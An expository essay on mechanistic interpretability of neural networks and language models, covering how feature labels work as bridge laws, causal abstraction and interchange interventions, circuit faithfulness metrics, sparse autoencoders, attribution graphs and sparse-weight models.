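A label such as "pathogen" is a bridge law. It links a number inside the network to a word that does not appear in the weights.

Suppose we want to derive the rule that a language model refuses requests about pathogens, and researchers have found a feature they call "pathogen". The derivation needs two links:

- If a request is about a pathogen, the feature is active.
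- If the feature is active, the model refuses.

They have the same form as the two links for the XOR network. If both hold without exception, the rule follows, even if requests about poisons also activate the feature.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a feature's input side, how its value depends on the input, from its output side, its effect on what the model produces. A label may cover only one of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated cases, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John, so nobody could derive the neuron's effect from it.

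### Links with exceptions

Researchers often choose a label by looking at the inputs that activate a component most strongly. If the top twenty are all about pathogens, they call the feature "pathogen". This is evidence that if the feature is strongly active, the request is about a pathogen. That is the converse of the first link, so Nagel's warning about the direction of a conditional applies. A feature that responded to only one pathogen request in a hundred could pass the same test.

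The converse also matters once the links have exceptions. Suppose 95 of 100 pathogen requests activate the feature, and the model refuses 95 per cent of all requests that activate it. It doesn't follow that the model refuses about 90 per cent of pathogen requests, because most of the requests that activate the feature may be about other things. If the feature is active on 1,900 requests, the model answers 5 per cent of them, or 95, and these could be exactly the 95 about pathogens. The rule would then fail for at least 95 of the 100 pathogen requests, even though each link is 95 per cent reliable.

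We can exclude this if we also know that 95 per cent of the requests that activate the feature are about pathogens. The feature is then active on 100 requests and the model answers five of them, so it refuses at least 90 of the 100 pathogen requests. An approximate deduction may therefore need evidence in both directions, even though a strict one can use one-way links.

### Examples, probes and written descriptions

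Labels based on top examples also depend on where researchers stop looking. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic. It responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It also seemed to have unrelated functions until a closer look showed that it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

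A probe starts from the concept instead. Researchers collect examples with and without it, then train a small model to distinguish them using the network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, adds up the activations with adjustable weights and checks whether the total is above a threshold. A good score on the training examples means little, because a linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually reproduce any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even a random one. A good score on new examples shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), researchers never settled how complex a probe may be before it starts to memorise the answers.

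Written descriptions are easier to test in both directions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in ordinary language. A second model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was random text.

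A 5 per cent error rate in a neuron's description can still be a problem if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires on 1 per cent of passages, and the description is wrong about 5 per cent of the passages that make it fire and 5 per cent of those that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the description correctly selects 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but it also selects 495 of the other 9,900. Only 16 per cent of the selected passages would activate the neuron.

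The team ran two harder tests. They had a model simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word from its description, then substituted the results for an ablated neuron's activations. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could repair. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. This second test is especially useful because it goes from description to activation, as the first link requires.

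Whether a label is a definition or a hypothesis depends on how people use it. If "the pathogen feature" just means the feature whose top examples are about pathogens, no experiment could show that the label is wrong. But to derive anything about other requests, we also need an empirical claim about when the feature is active, just as a new definition of temperature did not remove the need for a premise about thermometers. Even then, someone has to decide by convention how large an activation counts as "active" and how broadly to read "pathogen".

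### Swapping one value at a time

Causal abstraction tests the input and output sides together. We map states of the network to variables of a simpler algorithm, and require that changes inside the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends causal abstraction as an account of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation.

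The following example is adapted from theirs. The algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal (call the result B₁) and whether the last two are equal (B₂). It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are both true or both false. The network begins with four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the difference between the first two inputs, ignoring its sign. Call it d₁, and call h₃ + h₄ d₂. The rest of the network computes

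y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

The alignment map is the set of bridge laws that connects the labels to the network's values. Under this map, B₁ is true when h₁ equals h₂, B₂ is true when h₃ equals h₄, and the answer is "yes" when y is 0.

| d₁ | d₂ | B₁ | B₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | true | true | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | 0.01 | no |
| 1 | 0 | false | true | 0.01 | no |
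| 1 | 1 | false | false | 0 | yes |

The table shows that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. To find out whether h₁ and h₂ really do the work of B₁, we use an interchange intervention, which replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another:

1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 1, 0, 1). Here d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, say (1, 0, 0, 0), and record that h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.
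3. Run the base input again, but give h₁ and h₂ the values from the source. Now d₁ and d₂ are both 1, so the answer is "yes".
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. B₁ is false in the source and B₂ is false in the base, so the algorithm also answers "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two answers match. Here it is 100 per cent for all 256 pairs of base and source. We know this without running them, because every swap leads to one of the four rows in the table. An interchange is usually more informative than an ablation, because the algorithm has to predict a particular new answer, not just that something will change.

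The general definition of an exact match is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the change to the network into a change to the algorithm. The condition is that changing the network and then translating its states gives the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm with it. When this holds, every statement about what the algorithm would do after a permitted change can be deduced from the weights and the map, as Nagel's model requires.

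The map applies only to permitted values of h₁ and h₂, meaning those that some input produces. No input makes both positive. If someone forced both to be 5, the map would give "equal", but the rest of the network would behave as it does for very different inputs. The bridge law for temperature is similarly restricted to gases at equilibrium.

Large networks rarely have a separate group of neurons for each variable in the algorithm, so distributed alignment search learns an alignment map. The map converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. Researchers swap some of these numbers between two runs, then use the map's inverse to convert the result back into activations. They train the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible, then measure how often they match on new pairs of inputs.

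### Exact and approximate versions

The algorithm matches the network for inputs of 0 and 1, but the network accepts any numbers. Its output y is above zero exactly when one of the differences d₁ and d₂ is more than 199 times the other. If d₁ is 0.8 and d₂ is 0.002, neither pair is equal, so the algorithm answers "yes", but the network answers "no". With four random numbers between 0 and 1, the two disagree about 0.7 per cent of the time.

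In 2019, Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern extended the exact definition to high-level models that only approximate a system, by measuring the distance between the outcome the model predicts and the one the system produces. As with the small networks, to deduce behaviour we need to know the largest possible distance over all permitted changes, but interchange intervention accuracy is only an average. We could not learn from a score of 99.3 per cent that the failures are the cases where one difference is more than 199 times the other. If we knew that, we could state an exact rule instead of an approximation.

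### More links than explanations

Several explanations of the same network may get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues took the small XOR network in which they had found 85 working circuits and searched it for two candidate algorithms made of logic gates. They found 159 perfectly accurate ways to map the algorithms onto the neurons, including at least one for each algorithm. When they repeated the search on other networks with two hidden layers, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of perfect mappings but did not remove the problem.

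Some of this variety is harmless. Geiger and colleagues describe a second version of the four-input algorithm, which computes B₁, computes the final answer D directly from all four inputs, and copies D to the output. This version has no variable for B₂, but B₂ is true exactly when B₁ and D agree. We can therefore translate every state of one version into a state of the other without losing information.

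The two versions make the same predictions if we translate the change as well as the state. Changing only B₁ changes the answer in the first version but not in the second, where the output is just a copy of D. These are different changes, because changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed in the first version corresponds to changing both B₁ and D in the second. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but predict the same observations.

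One view is that several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps people predict or control the network. I think this is right when the explanations are translations of one another. It is less satisfactory when a neuron computes AND under one explanation and OR under another, because someone who wants to know what the neuron does learns very little. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions is not enough by itself to determine where the network represents each variable. For that we need an alignment that assigns each variable its own block of the network.

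Sutter and Minder's team proved that, with an unrestricted alignment map and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for every possible output there are some activations that lead to it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from its activations and assign each variable the value the algorithm gives it. After a swap, it can turn the new values into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network supplies only a code for each input and a way to produce each output.

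The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, that the order of the network's layers fits the order of the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task. The experiments show that the network does not always have to solve the task. The team gave sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The candidate algorithm works out the order of the names and answers "Juana". With a complicated map, the random models matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of swaps. On a version of the four-input equality task, random networks scored over 80 per cent.

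In 1984, the philosopher C. Ulises Moulines raised a similar worry about reducing one theory to another. Some philosophers had proposed treating theories as collections of mathematical structures and a reduction as a map between them. Moulines warned that such a map could exist between unrelated theories just because their structures had the right mathematical form, so he wanted a reduction to link the objects the theories are about as well. The random language models are a clear example of this problem, since a map connected them perfectly to an algorithm they could not carry out.

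### Restrictions on the map

The strictest proposal allows no rewriting of the network's activations, so each variable must have its own neurons. This excludes maps that compute the algorithm themselves, but it also misses any variable that the network spreads over neurons it uses for other things.

A common compromise is to allow only linear maps, which compute weighted sums of activations. Researchers often allow only rotations, which turn the axes without stretching anything. In Sutter and Minder's experiments, the score of a linear map rose during training roughly in line with the language model's ability, while a complicated map scored near 100 per cent throughout. The team took this as a reason to favour linear maps, but said they could not formalise the argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task. There is evidence that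 networks store some information in non-linear ways, which linear maps would miss.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also restricts its linear maps to ones that never increase the distance between two activations. This prevents a map from producing a variable by magnifying a trace that is too faint to matter.

Even rotations can create a connection that the network does not have. In an example from *Parasite Features*, a model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and we add one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. Let this neuron's value g be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one, and suppose the model predicts "are" when n is above zero and "is" otherwise.

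We can choose a map that treats g + n as one variable and g − n as another. For "The man next to the counter", g + n is −1.5 and g − n is −0.5. For "The woman next to the counter", g + n is 0.5. If we put this 0.5 into the run about the man and leave g − n alone, we get g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model now predicts "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the map combines g with n.

We could catch this case by giving the model both sentences unaltered, since it would predict "is" after each. A false connection is harder to detect when the candidate algorithm also gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. Researchers found such connections in trained language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using distributed alignment search with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that an explanation must match the network's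 behaviour under interventions, but that such a match is not enough.

The most useful requirement is probably that the map work on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and Minder's team tested their map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. Estimates of penetrance in genetics need the same kind of test. Testing on new inputs would expose a map that had memorised its examples, but it might not expose a false connection between two directions that exist for all inputs. To rule out a false connection, we need evidence that the network itself passes information from one direction to the other.

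### Different algorithms for the same sum

So far we have looked at one network that fits several explanations. Philosophers have paid more attention to the reverse case, multiple realisation, in which different systems have the same higher-level property. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor saw it as a reason to reject reduction. If both neurons and silicon chips could produce a mind, no single physical property would correspond to a given mental one, and a psychological law would have no single physical counterpart.

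*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) discusses Putnam's best-known example, in which a square peg 15/16 of an inch on each side fits through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of every particle would be at best a terrible explanation, full of irrelevant detail. The same sizes and shapes would give the same result with other particles.

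Sober replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. The peg's colour is irrelevant, but its particles are not, because they give the peg its shape. Similarly, even if different cigarettes contained different carcinogens, that would be no reason to stop studying how each carcinogen works. Putnam prefers more general explanations. Sober grants that science looks for general laws, but adds that it also looks for laws about the particular arrangements underneath.

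Jaegwon Kim replied instead that if two arrangements produce a property in quite different ways, we can reduce it separately for each kind of system. He also doubted that a property with very different realisations could support general laws. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so what we learn from samples of one may not hold for the other. Sarkar gave the simplest reply, which is that a reduction never needed a single lower-level property for each higher-level one, because one-way bridge laws are enough.

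Networks that add numbers modulo 59 are a good test of these replies. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that such networks can learn either the "clock", which is the rotation method that Nanda's team had found, or the "pizza" method. Researchers have produced a separate explanation for each algorithm, as in Kim's separate reductions. Sarkar's one-way links are also enough, because a network that carries out either algorithm adds correctly.

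To derive a law about every network that learns to add, we would also need the premise that there are no other algorithms, or a proof for each one. We have neither, and about a third of the networks that Yip's team trained did not fit their explanation. Multiple realisation therefore makes a general law harder to deduce, but it does not prevent us from deducing what a given network does. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. If that is right, the general law could follow from a description at a level between the weights and the behaviour.

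Whether the two kinds of network behave in the same way also depends on what we count as behaviour, because the clock and pizza algorithms follow the same rule about sums but produce different patterns of scores. In the clock algorithm, the score that a wave gives to the right answer is the same whichever numbers a and b we add. In the pizza algorithm, that score includes the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 1 when a and b are equal but only 0.027 for some pairs.

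### Whether a neuron has one job

The simplest bridge laws would match neurons to concepts one to one. For years most researchers thought this was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find features they could use instead of neurons.

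Several teams challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons need no more components than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that much of the early evidence for superposition came from errors, weak tools and an image model whose design had overloaded its later layers.

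Cammarata also says the figures depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing, and warns against treating them as precise. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". It makes sense to say this neuron has one job with offshoots, but "the text contains 'iy'" would be a false description of it, and a true one would have to list the cases. A neuron can therefore have one job in Cammarata's sense and still lack a simple bridge law.

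Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result concerns only output, so it does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons respond to only one kind of input. For example, the neuron that adds "John" responds to two unrelated subjects, so one word describes its output but a label for its input needs at least two parts. This is enough for a derivation, because we can use two one-way links into the neuron and one link out.

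Tigges and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. Most of the neurons they studied have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but they say some mix unrelated concepts. One neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The rare role would hardly affect an average score, but it could make a rule about Colorado fail on a text about a tornado.

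The evidence is weaker for the other half of a one-to-one link, that each concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact. They also report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen as detectors of harmful text usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because no single neuron corresponds to a concept such as "harmful".

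The number of links needed also matters. Tigges's team switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they tested at each step, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's estimate of 90 per cent. If it held for the largest Gemma model, roughly 29,000 of the neurons needed for a single token would have no single main job. A derivation that used all 286,000 would be far too long for anyone to follow.

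## Explanations of large models and the size of their errors

A language model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons to produce a single token, so an explanation that a person can read has to leave out most of the model. Researchers drop some components, or replace them with something simpler, and measure the explanation's error by how much the output changes. The size of the error depends on what they replace and how they average the results.

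### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model gives it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3 per cent of such sentences.

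According to Wang's team, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They describe a circuit of 26 heads, in which three groups do the main work:

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They look back to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the next group away from "John" (the S stands for "subject").
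- Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which by now is usually "Mary".

To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but carry no information about which name occurs twice. The team then compared the logit of the right name with the logit of the wrong one:

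faithfulness = (average logit difference of the circuit) / (average logit difference of the full model)

The full model's average difference is 3.56. With only the 26 heads intact it falls by 0.46, or 13 per cent, so the faithfulness is 87 per cent. Many researchers now also subtract what the model achieves with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues use

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

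where m is an average score, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all its components ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. If researchers ablate the circuit instead and keep everything else, the same formula should give 0, because nothing outside the circuit ought to be able to do the job.

Wang's circuit does badly on that kind of test. When the team removed all the name mover heads from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The team included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, then looked for further sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For the worst sets they found, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the original 3.56.

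The explanation also does not cover neurons. The team left every layer of neurons running throughout, and when they removed all of those layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87 per cent score therefore measures the 26 heads together with all of GPT-2's neurons, whose contribution nobody had explained.

### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same 26 heads in other ways that seem just as reasonable. The score fell when they used activations from another sentence instead of an average. It also fell when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence, instead of only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. The score rose when they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components. In the version of this test that most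 closely matched the claims Wang's team had made about the circuit, the median score was well above 100 per cent.

A score above 100 per cent is also an error, because it means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores can also fall below zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that 17 of 59 circuits from one automated method scored below 0.3 on the kind of data used to find them. Four of the 59 scored zero or less, which is no better than a fully ablated model.

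The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang's team averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher scores for the real circuit, and that a few sentences score tens of thousands of per cent.

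They don't think any single ablation method is simply the correct one. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from explicit code, so its workings were known in advance. It calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. If we set that connection to zero, the network loses the position information and fails, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. If we instead replace its value with the value from another input, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in both. Which circuit is right depends on whether we want to explain how the network tracks position.

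An ablation score therefore has to be reported with the ablation method used. Some newer software makes this easier. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results for several ablation methods.

Ranking circuits by faithfulness can also put the wrong one first. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. The team attribute this to the remaining components receiving altered inputs, which make them behave differently than in the intact model. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking was correct in 96.

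These results are somewhat less damaging than they sound. Geng and colleagues also used an ablation to count the reproduced answers, so their "better" circuit is better only under that ablation. Faithfulness does separate real circuits from arbitrary ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits ranked above 100 random sets of connections of the same size. The scores seem good enough to show that a circuit is involved in a behaviour, but too unstable to support a claim that it accounts for 87 per cent of it.

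### Why the best circuit is hard to find

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to test. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a search could find the best circuit without testing every candidate. It covers feedforward networks and treats each neuron as a component.

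They proved that it is NP-complete to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a single input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but every known general method for finding one can take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be nearly as small as possible.

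If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because it might fail on any one of those inputs.

A fast method can solve an easier problem by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The resulting circuit works and contains at least one neuron it needs, though many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit "quasi-minimal". They suggest that popular automated methods, which also remove components one by one, mostly find circuits of this kind. This would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts and fail outside the data used to find them.

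The theorems cover the worst case, and trained networks could be easier, although the team thinks the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The theorems also require the circuit's output to equal the network's. Published circuits only approximate that output, a case the team leaves to future work.

### Sparse autoencoders and the loss they recover

A circuit made of heads leaves the neurons unexplained. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to describe activations themselves, by rewriting them as a combination of a few features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations:

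f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and f is a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. The second line adds up the active features to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Researchers train the autoencoder to make x̂ close to x while using few features.

To see how much the reconstruction misses, they put x̂ in place of x, let the rest of the model run, and measure its loss on ordinary text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the resulting score in a form equivalent to

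loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the loss of the intact model, L̂ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss when all the activations at that point are set to zero.

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0, removing the layer's activations raises it to 8.0, and replacing them with the reconstruction gives 3.2. The loss recovered is (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 96 per cent. This figure depends heavily on how much removal raises the loss. The same reconstruction would score 80 per cent if removal raised the loss only to 4.0, and 98 per cent if removal raised it to 13.0. Setting activations to zero in the residual stream of a language model raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

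An increase of 0.2 in loss can also be a large error. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token, so the increase means that this probability is typically 18 per cent lower. If loss is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of training computation, roughly what early measurements on language models suggested, then lowering it from 3.2 to 3.0 takes (3.2/3.0)²⁰, or about 3.6, times as much computation. The same 0.2 reduction requires more computation when a model is closer to the lowest possible loss.

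*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss. But when its reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computation. The second figure gives a much better idea of what the reconstruction leaves out, although both describe the same substitution.

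The increase in loss may also be uneven, since many tokens, such as the end of a common word, are easy to predict. The average would rise by 0.2 if the loss rose by 4 on one token in 20 and stayed the same on the rest. The model would then be about 55 times less likely to predict those tokens correctly. If those tokens required arithmetic or a rare fact, the reconstruction would have lost an ability while still producing fluent text.

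### What the autoencoder misses

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoder errors are far from random. For three language models of 2 to 9 billion weights, they used a linear formula to predict the error x − x̂ from x. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error. Predictions of the error's size alone accounted for more of the variance, 70 to 95 per cent for most autoencoders.

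Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The error is therefore more systematic than measurement noise, which cancels out over many observations.

The part of an autoencoder's error that a linear formula can predict shrinks as the autoencoder gets larger, and probably contains features it has yet to learn. The rest, the non-linear part, stays about the same size if the number of active features is fixed, so adding more features may never remove it. Engels and colleagues found that both parts increase the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar pattern for autoencoders trained only on clinical text. These had smaller errors than general autoencoders, but a larger share of their error was non-linear.

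An autoencoder with one feature for every pattern of activations that ever occurs would have no reconstruction error, but it would explain nothing, like a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are measurements. This is why *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, treats good reconstruction with few features as necessary but not sufficient.

Researchers still use loss recovered as a score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a guarantee about what information survives in the reconstruction, but the guarantee is for new readouts fitted to the reconstruction. It does not imply that the model's later layers, whose weights are fixed, can use that information, and explaining the model's behaviour requires knowing whether they can.

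### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model, but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a way to follow the whole path from prompt to output. The team trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's layers of neurons. The transcoder converts the input to a layer into a few active features, then uses them to predict what that layer and later ones will add.

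Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from a company that specialises in interpretability, distinguishes two ways to use the transcoder. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions throughout, so the errors of one layer affect the next. A local replacement model adds back whatever the transcoder missed. Researchers build attribution graphs from the local version:

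1. Run the original model on one prompt, and fix the attention patterns at the values they take there.
2. Replace each layer of neurons with the transcoder's features plus an error term, which is the difference between the layer's true output and the prediction.
3. Calculate how much each token, feature and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the weak contributions, then group and label what is left.

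Once everything else is fixed, the model is linear around a given prompt. A feature's contribution to a target is then its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

With its error terms, a local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only for the prompt it was built on. Suppose a layer's true output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8.5. An error term of 1.5 makes up the difference. On another prompt, the true output might again be 10 but the prediction 7. Adding the old error term would then give 8.5 instead of 10, and we would have to run the original model to find the correct error term, 3.

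We can strictly deduce the output for one prompt from the complete graph, before anyone removes the weak contributions. But some of the premises are error terms, which we can only learn by running the model we are trying to explain. This resembles Woolley's complaint that chemists put a molecule's structure into the calculation "by hand". Sharkey and colleagues make a related objection, that error terms in general contain "everything else".

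Researchers therefore measure how much of a graph depends on its error terms. The completeness score is the share of contributions to each step that comes from features or tokens, giving more weight to steps that affect the output most. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which improves how the transcoder distributes its features across layers, reports average scores of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts.

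These two numbers are compatible, because if each step keeps 90 per cent of the influence, a path of five steps keeps 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Even with this improved transcoder, well over a third of the influence on the output passes through something unexplained.

Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed without explaining them, and neither score measures this gap. In Wang's sentences, the important step is that the name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". An attribution graph would take that as given and show only its effects.

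Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is useful because published examples usually come from the successful quarter. Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of model, including those that read or generate images. Each graph still has a narrow scope. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies image generators, one graph explains one feature at one place in the image and one step of the generating process.

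### Models trained with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to analyse. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron connects to a few dozen others, whereas a neuron in an ordinary model might connect to thousands.

For each of several simple tasks, the team then removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this uses two neurons and one attention head:

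1. The first layer's two neurons respond to the opening mark. One detects that there is a quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The model predicts the matching mark.

OpenAI's circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and removing the circuit's few connections makes the model fail. Wang's circuit did fairly well on the first of these tests but had trouble with the second, because GPT-2 has backup components. Since the first test of OpenAI's circuit leaves no other part of the model running, the explanation covers the neurons as well as the head. The circuit is small enough that someone might be able to prove the rule from the weights, as others have done for networks that add, though OpenAI reports only test results.

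The drawback is that this is a different model. For a given size, more zeros make the circuits simpler but the model less capable, although larger models can improve on both counts. The sparse models are far smaller than leading ones, and the researchers say that large parts of them remain unexplained. The researchers have only partial explanations for more complicated tasks, such as keeping track of a variable's type.

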